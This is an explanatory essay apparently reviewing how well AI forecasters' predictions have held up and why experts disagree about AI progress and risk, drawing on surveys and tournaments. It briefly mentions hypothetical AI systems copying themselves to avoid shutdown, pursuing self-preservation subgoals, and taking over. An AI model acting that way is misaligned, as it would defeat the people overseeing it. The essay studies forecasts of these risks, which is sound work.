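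Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests. He said he would count problem 6, which is usually the hardest, unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case he would use problem 3. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which nearly all the human contestants had failed to solve. But that year problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the solution didn't count under his rule. AlphaProof had also taken much longer than the contest allows.

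The deadline was also ambiguous, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025 and Christiano of an AI built before that summer's contest. Christiano discussed the ambiguity on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, and later confirmed that the answer was yes. His confirmation is more credible than most because it went against him.

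The 2025 IMO result was partly luck. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. With one more problem of medium difficulty, the medal would have been better evidence of what the models could do.

### Gary Marcus and Rodney Brooks

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who once founded a machine-learning company, but he is best known as a critic of deep learning. His most famous claim is the title of a March 2022 article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Three months later, Minerva improved sharply on the MATH benchmark, and ChatGPT followed that November. The title is too vague to score as right or wrong, because Marcus can reply that he meant reliability, and language models do still make things up.

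Marcus's yearly lists are better. In 2024 he predicted seven to ten models at about the level of GPT-4, price wars, no robust fix for invented facts, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. Most of this was right, and Marcus thought the list had held up well. He also predicted no massive advance. That September OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering and was far better at mathematics than earlier models, so a strict grader might mark that prediction wrong.

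He published 25 predictions for 2025, grouped by confidence. He correctly predicted that artificial general intelligence would not arrive that year and that AI agents would remain unreliable. He was wrong to suggest, with medium confidence, that big AI companies' valuations could start to fall, since OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and October.

Some enthusiasts did much worse that year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded claims, includes a forecast of a 75% score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The best score was 37.2%. But Marcus's safest predictions were that something wouldn't happen within twelve months, and someone who knew nothing about AI could have got most of those right.

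Marcus has a longer bet with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, such as writing Pulitzer-quality books. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. Those terms are fair only if AI has a 10 in 11 chance, or about 91%, of doing at least eight. Marcus could sensibly have accepted them even if he thought AI would probably succeed, so winning would be only weak evidence for his views.

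The roboticist Rodney Brooks falls between the two groups. He ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, but he did not make his name in deep learning. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. In many of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year.

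He has done well on driverless cars. When several companies were promising them within two or three years, he said that driverless taxis would not be running in ten major American cities before 2025. By the start of 2025, Waymo had opened its service to the public in three cities.

Brooks's marking of his own predictions has been less convincing on AI. He predicted that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would arrive between 2023 and 2027. At the start of 2024 he announced that it had arrived, citing large language models such as ChatGPT, which are deep-learning systems. He was right that something big was coming, but his wording implied that it would replace deep learning, and a less friendly judge would have marked the prediction wrong.

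Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions also can't fail until the event happens, so a forecaster who gives very late dates will have a perfect record for years. To find out whether Brooks knew more than someone who always says "not yet", we would need to see whether the events happen soon after his dates or decades later.

### Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Dario Amodei

Geoffrey Hinton made one of the best-known failed forecasts in AI despite his deep-learning credentials. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he said "People should stop training radiologists now", because it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten.

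By 2021 some systems matched radiologists at particular tasks, such as finding breast cancer on mammograms, but none could read the full range of scans. American hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and in 2025 their training programmes offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

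That defence is partly fair. Hinton knew more than almost anyone about how neural networks recognise images, and they did improve quickly. But he also gave career advice, and whether it was sound depended on what else radiologists do, how hospitals buy software and who is liable for a missed tumour. Anyone who took the advice in 2016 would have given up a well-paid job that was in growing demand.

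LeCun's record is similarly mixed. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake made mostly of learning without labelled examples, with learning from rewards as just the cherry on top. Language models later got most of their ability in roughly this way, by predicting unlabelled text. But he was wrong about how much they could learn from text alone. On a podcast in January 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. Less than a year later ChatGPT, which had learned only from text, correctly answered a question about his example.

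LeCun also had a mathematical argument against language models. Suppose each fragment of text that a model writes has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course. The chance that an answer of *n* fragments is correct is then:

(1 − *e*)^*n*

With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 fragments would be right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 fragments would almost never be right. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if a model can't recover from a mistake. Newer models often notice and correct their own errors, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they write more. In March 2023 LeCun also predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would be using models of this kind. That prediction can't be fully judged until 2028, but nearly all the leading systems still work this way.

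Dario Amodei, who worked on deep learning at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, made a more precise forecast. In March 2025 he said AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and essentially all of it within a year, but he did not say whose code. In October he said the 90% figure had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers. Most listeners had understood him to mean the industry as a whole, where it had not come true. Even Google was reporting that AI wrote only about half of its code.

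Amodei's company sells programming tools, so he had a commercial reason to sound confident, and he was judging his own forecast with figures that outsiders couldn't check. But the share of code that AI writes has risen very quickly, and someone who expected little change in 2025 would have been further off. Kokotajlo, who is not a sceptic, told Collier that Amodei had also been too optimistic about when artificial general intelligence would arrive. Kokotajlo named another practitioner, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, as one of the people who had been most right, for saying in the 2000s that it would arrive in the late 2020s, although it is too early to check that forecast.

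### How many good records are luck?

Imagine 200 people who know nothing about AI. Each makes ten independent guesses about events that are as likely to happen as not. The chance that a given person gets at least eight right is the number of ways to get eight, nine or ten, divided by the number of possible results:

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 5.5%

So about 11 of the 200 will get eight or more right by chance, and there is an 18% chance that at least one gets all ten. If journalists then interview only those 11, readers will see excellent records from people who have no skill.

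Now suppose that 10 of the 200 are skilled and get each question right 80% of the time. About seven of them will get eight or more right, along with about ten of the 190 guessers. A person with such a record then has about a 40% chance of being skilled, up from 5% before anyone saw the score, so a good record is substantial evidence of skill. But the group of 17 will get only about 62% of the next ten questions right, after getting at least 80% of the first ten.

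Real forecasts about AI are also less independent than these guesses. If all ten questions depended on whether language models would improve quickly, half of the 200 people would have guessed yes and would now have perfect records. Kokotajlo's claims about chatbots, revenue and assistants came true partly because language models did improve quickly. He had also based his figures for computing power on the work of Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, so some of his successes and errors came from her. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a later review of her forecast, which found that she did well on how much companies would spend and how far the price of computing would fall. But she assumed that training methods would improve by 30% a year, and the review put the real figure at about 200%.

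Vague wording makes luck harder to detect. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland points out that vague claims are more likely to come true than detailed ones. Spicer had to grade statements such as "The hype is building", which would probably be true in most years. Kokotajlo's detailed stories contain more errors than a cautious essay would, but a correct detail in them is better evidence of skill. In 2021 he challenged future critics to produce an equally detailed story that they had written that year and that had turned out more accurate. The challenge is reasonable, but it excludes people who wisely chose not to write such a story.

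We also don't see everything a forecaster believed. Kokotajlo meant to continue his 2021 story, and has since said that he expected it to lead to an AI takeover in 2027. He found that part difficult and never finished it, so readers who now admire the story are judging only the years he published.

Fame also affects which forecasts people remember. Few people outside a small online community read Kokotajlo's essay in 2021, and many more have read it since its forecasts turned out well. If he had been wrong, hardly anyone would know. Hinton was already famous, so people still bring up his mistake about radiologists ten years later. Comparing the two would make outsiders look better than they are, because nobody has collected the forecasts of all the philosophers who wrote about AI in 2021.

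### From capabilities to jobs and catastrophes

Kokotajlo was better at predicting what AI would be able to do than how people would use it. He expected governments, parties and companies to use language models for propaganda on a huge scale, and he now thinks he was probably wrong. He isn't sure why or by how much, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. Hinton was also less accurate about jobs than about what AI could do with images. Both records fit Ballantyne's warning about questions that draw on several fields.

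People's accuracy seems to vary from subject to subject, so a good record on one should count for less on another. *AI 2027* was more accurate about OpenAI's revenue than about SWE-bench scores, and Brooks was more accurate about when driverless taxis would reach customers than about the future of deep learning.

Kokotajlo takes a modest view of what his 2021 essay shows about *AI 2027*. When Collier asked how much more she should trust him because of it, he said "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either". The newer scenario looks fewer years ahead but covers more technical changes, including AI that improves itself, and each extra step makes the whole story less likely. Kokotajlo also argued that two hundred years ago, economists who distrust extraordinary claims would have failed to foresee the Industrial Revolution. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history, a prediction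 that no such revolution was about to begin would have been correct, and Kokotajlo accepted the point.

Forecasts of risk are even harder to grade, because so few have resolved. As a commenter on the grading of *AI 2027* points out, anyone can check a benchmark score or a revenue figure, but nobody can grade the claim that a model is safely under control until something goes badly wrong. Yudkowsky's old forecast about nanotechnology is one of the few extinction predictions whose deadline has passed.

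Christiano estimated in advance how much an AI winning Olympiad gold would change his mind about larger questions. He expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Those are big changes for a single contest, though he also wrote that the bet had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence. He listed no update to the chance that AI would kill everyone. Someone could have agreed with Yudkowsky's 16% forecast for the Olympiad and also with Garfinkel's much lower estimate of the danger.

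## Does professional background explain disagreement about AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for differences between professions in the first three surveys of LEAP, its monthly panel on AI, and found very few. Readers often expect economists to doubt that AI will change much and people who work at AI companies to think it will change everything. If that were true, deciding whose forecast to believe would largely mean choosing a profession.

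### 408 comparisons

The institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, two groups at a time, on each question where a higher or lower answer clearly implied faster AI progress. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 32 of the 408 tests (7.8%), meaning that two groups with identical views would differ by that much less than 5% of the time. The institute said this was similar to what chance would produce.

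Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results (408 × 0.05). If the tests were independent, it would produce 32 or more only about 1% of the time, so 32 would be fairly good evidence that the professions differ on some questions.

But the tests weren't independent, because the same people answered many of the questions. If the institute happened to recruit a few unusually cautious economists, their answers could produce significant gaps on many questions at once. If the tests came in blocks of four that always gave the same result, chance would still produce about 20 significant results on average, but the number would vary much more, reaching 32 or more about one time in seven. The institute's reading is therefore reasonable, though the count doesn't prove it.

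The groups, with 68 to 119 members each, were also small enough to hide real differences. With two groups of 76, a true difference of a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely individual answers spread) would produce a significant result only about a third of the time. The difference would have to be nearly half a standard deviation for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. So the comparison is good evidence against a very large difference between the professions, but only weak evidence that they agree.

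The experts disagreed with one another. When the institute asked what share of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 would come from AI-discovered drugs, a quarter of the experts said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less.

The professions may also differ more than the panel suggests, because the institute recruited economists who study AI. An economist who thought AI was a passing fad would be less likely to have written about it or to sign up for three years of monthly surveys on it.

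### The panel and the laboratory leaders

LEAP's experts expected much slower change than the heads of AI companies did. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". That May he said AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought artificial general intelligence would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind more cautiously estimated perhaps five to ten years.

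The median LEAP expert, by contrast, expected the number of white-collar jobs in America to grow by 2% by 2030. The existing trend would have given 6.8%, so the experts expected hiring to slow, but not the collapse that Amodei described. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because Amodei said what could happen, and someone whose central estimate is 2% growth can still think mass unemployment is possible.

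The panel's industry members, 20 of whom worked for leading AI companies, forecast much like everyone else, which suggests that working at a laboratory doesn't explain the gap. But 20 people are too few to show whether laboratory staff agree with their bosses. Leaders' forecasts could also differ from those of ordinary engineers because leaders have to raise money and see all of their company's unreleased work. Reporters also tend to quote the leaders who make the boldest claims.

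### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Experts might disagree about economic growth because they expect AI to have different capabilities, or because they expect the same capabilities to have different effects. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that expectations about capabilities explained most of the disagreement. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by surveying 69 economists, 52 people who worked at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

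Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it beats people at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents gave a probability for each scenario, forecast the economy without assuming any of them, then forecast it again assuming each in turn.

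The average economist gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. The economists' median forecast for American economic growth in the late 2040s was 3.5% a year if that scenario happened, and 2.5% without assuming any scenario.

Karger and colleagues then split the variance of the forecasts, which is the square of the standard deviation, into four parts. If you repeatedly picked an expert at random and then picked an outcome at random according to that expert's probabilities, the outcomes would vary partly because each expert is unsure and partly because the experts disagree. Both the uncertainty and the disagreement can be about which scenario will happen or what follows from it, which gives the four parts. The table shows the results for the economists and AI specialists together. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

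| Source of variation in forecasts for 2050 | GDP growth | Labour force participation |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert's own uncertainty about what a scenario would do | 69.1% | 44.7% |
| Disagreement between experts about what it would do | 26.3% | 51.5% |
| Each expert's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Disagreement between experts about which will happen | 0.3% | 0.4% |

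Most of the variation in growth forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between experts. Nearly all of the disagreement was about economic effects. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities. That figure is too high because it includes all the variation between scenarios, most of which comes from experts' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

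Disagreement about AI capabilities explains only a tiny share of the variation in growth forecasts because the experts didn't expect capabilities to affect growth much. Suppose rapid progress would add 1 percentage point to growth, and experts' probabilities for rapid progress typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points. That disagreement would change their growth forecasts by only 0.1 of a point (1 × 0.10), while the standard deviation of all the growth forecasts was 2.2 points.

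Someone who thinks such machines could raise growth to 30% a year, as some economists have discussed, would get a very different answer. A few respondents forecast growth well above 10%, but Karger and colleagues capped forecasts at 10% so that extreme answers wouldn't dominate the pooled results. The cap is sensible for most purposes, but it limits the influence of the people for whom the choice of scenario matters most.

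They also merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, although economists disagreed widely about the slow one. A quarter of them gave it less than 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The calculation counted any effect of this on their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so two experts who accept the same one may still imagine very different machines in 2050. The forecasts for 2030 largely avoid this last problem and give a similar result. On growth, disagreement about effects made up 15.5% of the variance and disagreement about scenarios 0.4%. Cunningham was probably wrong about these respondents, but the survey provides little evidence about people who expect explosive growth.

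### Where the professions do differ

None of the four parts distinguishes between professions. Karger and colleagues say that differences between groups were small compared with those within them. This is true of most of the forecasts, but less so of those about what would happen if AI advanced rapidly. They also gave a shorter version of their survey to the LEAP panel in February 2026. The results are below, with the middle half of each group's answers in brackets.

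| Group | Median chance of the rapid scenario | Median annual growth in the late 2040s if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% (10–30%) | 4.0% (3.1–5.6%) |
| Computer scientists | 15% (10–25%) | 5.5% (3.8–10.0%) |
| AI industry and policy staff | 23% (12–30%) | 6.0% (3.7–11.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 15% (10–28%) | 3.4% (2.5–5.1%) |

The computer scientists thought rapid progress slightly less likely than the economists did, but they expected it to have a larger effect on the economy. The median forecast from industry and policy staff was higher than three-quarters of the economists' forecasts. The pattern had been the same in the larger survey, where the median was 3.5% for economists and 5.3% for AI specialists.

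Profession seems to matter here, but the question is about economics. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to make workers measurably more productive. They presumably know that history better than a computer scientist does. But people had to operate those tools, and an engineer could reasonably doubt that machines able to do most human work would spread as slowly.

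The median economist in the larger survey gave the rapid scenario a 10% chance, half of what the median economist on the LEAP panel gave. This gap between two groups of economists is wider than any gap between professions in the table. Karger and colleagues suggest that the two samples differed, or that some people changed their minds, since the larger survey began four months earlier. Only about 3% of the experts invited to the larger survey finished it, and it took eight hours on average.

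### Estimates of extinction

Superforecasters and subject experts have disagreed much more about whether humanity will survive. In the XPT, the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These figures cover every cause. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%.

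The tournament's months of discussion changed few minds about these risks, and some participants later blamed the format. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had wanted to set up calls because he had never changed his mind in a comment thread.

### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. This gave participants a better chance to persuade each other than the institute's previous project had. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and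 two domain experts.

The sceptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, writing to one another and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the discussions weren't what had changed their estimates.

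The institute had asked the sceptics and the worried group to look for cruxes, which are events that would change people's minds if they happened, or if they didn't. Most had to be events that anyone could check by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments for such dangers but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The worried group said several more years without one would reassure them.

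Even so, learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The institute points out that a much better crux was unlikely to exist. If the worried participants had expected tests before 2030 to prove them wrong, they would already have lowered their estimates.

Despite their different headline forecasts, the two groups gave similar answers to some other questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

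### Long arguments

The institute traced much of the disagreement to different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants began from what happened to other large mammals when humans reached their continents. The worried participants were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps.

A reader of the institute's summary questioned whether that last difference was one of worldview. To find out, we would have to check whether the worried group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. Another reader thought the difference came from the positions themselves, since people who predict something unprecedented can't just point to the past and have to offer a theory. A third replied that this was no defence, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

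Long arguments can favour either side. If five independent things each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Extinction therefore has about a 33% chance if it requires all five, but about a 67% chance if survival requires them. One commenter noted that the worried group began its summary of its own view by claiming that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and that the sceptics left this claim out when they summarised that view. The omission casts some doubt on the institute's finding that the groups understood each other's arguments well.

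The project is weak evidence about the effect of profession because the organisers chose people who already disagreed. Two of the sceptics were domain experts, so expertise in the subject doesn't always make people worried. The organisers didn't require any of the 22 participants to work on training neural networks, so the project can't show what practitioners would have concluded after 80 hours of the same reading.

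### Would more knowledge settle it?

Specialists disagree with one another about the limitations of deep learning, which suggests that a lack of knowledge about it isn't the main reason people disagree about AI. The researcher Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020. Fifteen worked in machine learning or computer science, and most of the others were philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians or neuroscientists. In her study, published in 2021, they named 40 limitations of deep learning but disagreed about how serious these were.

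Cremer found five topics that optimists and pessimists both used to support their case: abstraction, generalisation, explanatory models, planning, and learning by intervening in the world. For example, pessimists said that neural networks don't form abstract concepts, and optimists said that they do. Optimists thought more data and computing power might be enough to produce reasoning and planning, while pessimists thought some essential insight was missing, and often supported this with what they knew about animal intelligence.

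The interviews took place more than two years before ChatGPT. Several skills that pessimists thought deep learning lacked, including language and reasoning, have since improved greatly, mostly through methods the optimists favoured. But the study can't show which profession judged best, because Cremer chose people for the variety of their arguments and didn't count how many in each field held each view. She also conducted and classified all the interviews herself, so another researcher might have found different sources of disagreement.

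Knowledge of AI safety might matter more for forecasts of risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. He asked how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. (Field's abstract says that just 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

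People who knew the term better were less likely to say that others exaggerate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation for this question was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation), although Field calls the link between knowledge and concern strong.

The way Field found his respondents may explain some of that link. Only about a tenth of them worked on AI safety, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. People join such programmes because they are worried about AI, and then learn the vocabulary. On a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate the risks, the safety researchers averaged 1.6, while academics and industry staff were close together at 3.3 and 3.6. Only about 10% of the people Field invited replied, and he acknowledges that those interested in safety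 may have been more likely to do so.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field as showing that experts disagree partly because some have had more exposure to safety arguments than others. In an experiment that could have tested this, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk, and asked for their opinions before and after. None of the passages had a clear effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, and months of study might do more. But the experiment doesn't support the claim that ignorance of safety arguments causes scepticism, and the correlation between the two isn't enough to establish it.

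### Temperament and company

The same paper lists rough public estimates of "p(doom)", a slang term for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Yann LeCun's is about 0% and Geoffrey Hinton's is about 50%. They shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, so a difference in technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap.

In the XPT, participants who gave a high probability of disaster from AI also tended to give high probabilities for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Technical knowledge of AI can't easily explain this, since it doesn't help anyone estimate the chance of nuclear war. A general sense of how fragile the world is would explain it better.

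Social ties could also produce this pattern. Effective altruists have worried about all three dangers for years, and many of the tournament's experts had attended their meetups. Someone who joined the community because of one danger would soon hear about the others from people they trusted. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. A group of worried or unworried experts may therefore hold far fewer independent opinions than it has members.

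## Which AI questions require deep-learning knowledge?

Anyone who wants an AI forecast still has to choose whom to listen to, even if a forecaster's profession explains little of what they believe. Some writers would trust people who work with the newest systems, and others would trust people with tested forecasting records. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker, would judge the arguments directly. Two Princeton computer scientists would keep everyone's numerical estimates of extinction risk out of policy.

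### Following the people who use the systems

Ajeya Cotra spent years studying AI timelines at Open Philanthropy. Around the start of 2025 she wrote that she now deferred heavily on the subject to Ryan Greenblatt and other engineers at METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. She thought they understood the theoretical arguments as deeply as she did, and they had much more experience getting useful work out of the latest models, which she still didn't use regularly.

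Her own forecasts had gone wrong in two directions. She had helped to fund tests of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and had expected AI agents to master them in two to three years, but they seemed on course to do it in about half that time. She had also expected agents that could reliably book flights and restaurants to arrive before agents that could do an hour's programming, but they hadn't.

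Cotra trusted employees of AI companies less. She found them less rigorous about the theory, and some had predicted artificial general intelligence between 2020 and 2025, which she would have expected given their incentives and social circle. Someone replied that most of these employees don't spend their days finding out how much work current systems can do, so they may not have the most relevant experience. By that standard, a person could publish deep-learning research for years without acquiring the knowledge Cotra valued.

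People with deep-learning knowledge can still be badly surprised. Cotra later joined METR, and in January 2026 she forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. At the time, the best model could do tasks that take a person about five hours. She predicted 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she called this forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. She also worked out what she would have predicted by extending past trends.

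| Period used for the trend | Time for the horizon to double | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2024 to 2025 | 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Anyone could have made these calculations from METR's published data. The hard part was deciding which period to use, and she hadn't learned that from working at METR. Her forecast may never be scored properly, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. METR estimated 12 hours for the model that changed her mind, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

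Greenblatt had been too cautious as well. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Cotra's deference may still have been sensible, since the people she deferred to only had to know more than she did.

### Following tested forecasters

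Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks superforecasters' opinions should hardly change anyone's mind about AI. He would defer to people who had a good record on the subject itself, or who worked in a field that weeds out false beliefs, as mathematics does. He would also defer to people who repeatedly changed his mind with sound arguments, or who were honest and much smarter than he was. He thinks superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI. He pointed out that they had repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores, and said that those he had met knew little about the technology.

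Several people with forecasting experience agreed with him. One, who had worked at Metaculus, said professional forecasters often knew almost nothing about the arguments that AI is dangerous and had no interest in learning them. Another commenter suggested placing questions on a spectrum from geopolitics to chess. A superforecaster might predict a war better than most specialists, but nobody would ask one for the best chess move. It isn't obvious where long-range AI forecasts belong on that spectrum.

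One defender of superforecasters accepted that their poor benchmark forecasts counted against them, but questioned how much. AI's effects depend on regulation and the spread of technology as well as on what the systems can do, and nobody has a proven record of forecasting all of these. The defender would start from the superforecasters' opinion and then move towards the views of people who had been more accurate, such as Kokotajlo and Greenblatt. How far to move should depend on which questions those people had got right, because knowing how quickly benchmark scores rise is little help in estimating the risk of catastrophe.

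The defender also said Larsen's argument was partly circular, because he used his own opinions about AI to decide that the superforecasters reasoned badly. Larsen replied that we have to use our own judgment to assess someone's arguments. He thought the real disagreement was over which past cases to compare AI with. Someone who compares AI with earlier technologies will consider extinction very unlikely, but Larsen thinks AI is more like the arrival of a new species.

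Larsen seems right about the 2022 benchmark forecasts. But his claim that superforecasters' views should lead to "basically no update" is now too strong for benchmarks. In 2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel predicted that METR's time horizons would grow at least as fast as the experts expected. Nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction, so Larsen's first condition also excludes his own side on that question.

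### Judging the arguments directly

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued that no job or credential makes someone an expert on when to expect transformative AI, by which he meant AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Comparing AI models with brains requires neuroscience, estimating the cost of future training requires curve-fitting, and judging whether economic growth could explode requires economic history. He thought relying only on AI researchers would be like relying on solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change, because they know part of the picture but specialise in building things.

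Karnofsky compared forecasting transformative AI to forecasting an election, which is a different job from studying how governments work. After reading reports on each part of the question, he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. These figures were close to the 20%, 50% and 70% he took from a survey of AI researchers. His method therefore made little difference to the forecast, perhaps partly because he took the survey into account.

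Karnofsky raised the obvious objection himself. The people discussing these questions were few, similar to one another and cut off from other scholars, and they had reached the flattering conclusion that they lived in the most important century in history. A sceptic might want to wait until hundreds of independent experts had checked the argument. Karnofsky agreed that the group was insular but thought waiting could do too much harm, as it would have if climate science had not existed when emissions began to rise. He also hoped that publishing the argument would attract anyone who could refute it.

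This is a good reason to investigate a claim before experts agree on it, but a weaker reason to be confident in it. Potential critics may not take the time to refute an argument that looks strange to them. Open Philanthropy did pay outside specialists to review its work, and *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* found that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports. But an economist who reviews the report on growth doesn't thereby endorse the predicted dates, and someone still has to combine the reports into a forecast.

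### Keeping the number out of policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They don't mind people making such estimates, and they accept that companies may find them helpful. But they think governments owe people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that nobody can justify these numbers.

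Forecasters have to rely on personal judgment to estimate the risk of extinction by AI, because they have no similar cases to learn from and no theory comparable to the physics of asteroid impacts. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can use that physics and counts of thousands of small impacts to estimate the risk from large asteroids, which nobody has seen hit the Earth. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk from AI ran from 0.25% to 12%.

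A good track record doesn't solve the problem, they argue, because scores hardly reveal whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. Suppose forecaster F always knows an event's true probability, *p*. Forecaster G knows it too, but never says less than 1%. When *p* is below 1%, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by only:

(0.01 − *p*)²

This can't exceed 0.0001, and it matters for only one event in a hundred if probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each need to make about a trillion forecasts before F had a 95% chance of scoring better. With the log score, they would each need about a hundred million.

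Those totals are large partly because F and G answer different questions in the example, so one may be luckier than the other. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of these would concern events with a chance below 1%, so a very large tournament might collect enough. But forecasters who had accurately forecast a thousand ordinary rare events might still know nothing about extinction, so the lack of similar cases is the stronger part of the argument.

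Molly Hickman, who was working for Metaculus at the time, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people who avoid probabilities still make forecasts, but in words such as "negligible", which different readers interpret differently. A numerical forecast can also be useful because readers can track how it changes. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

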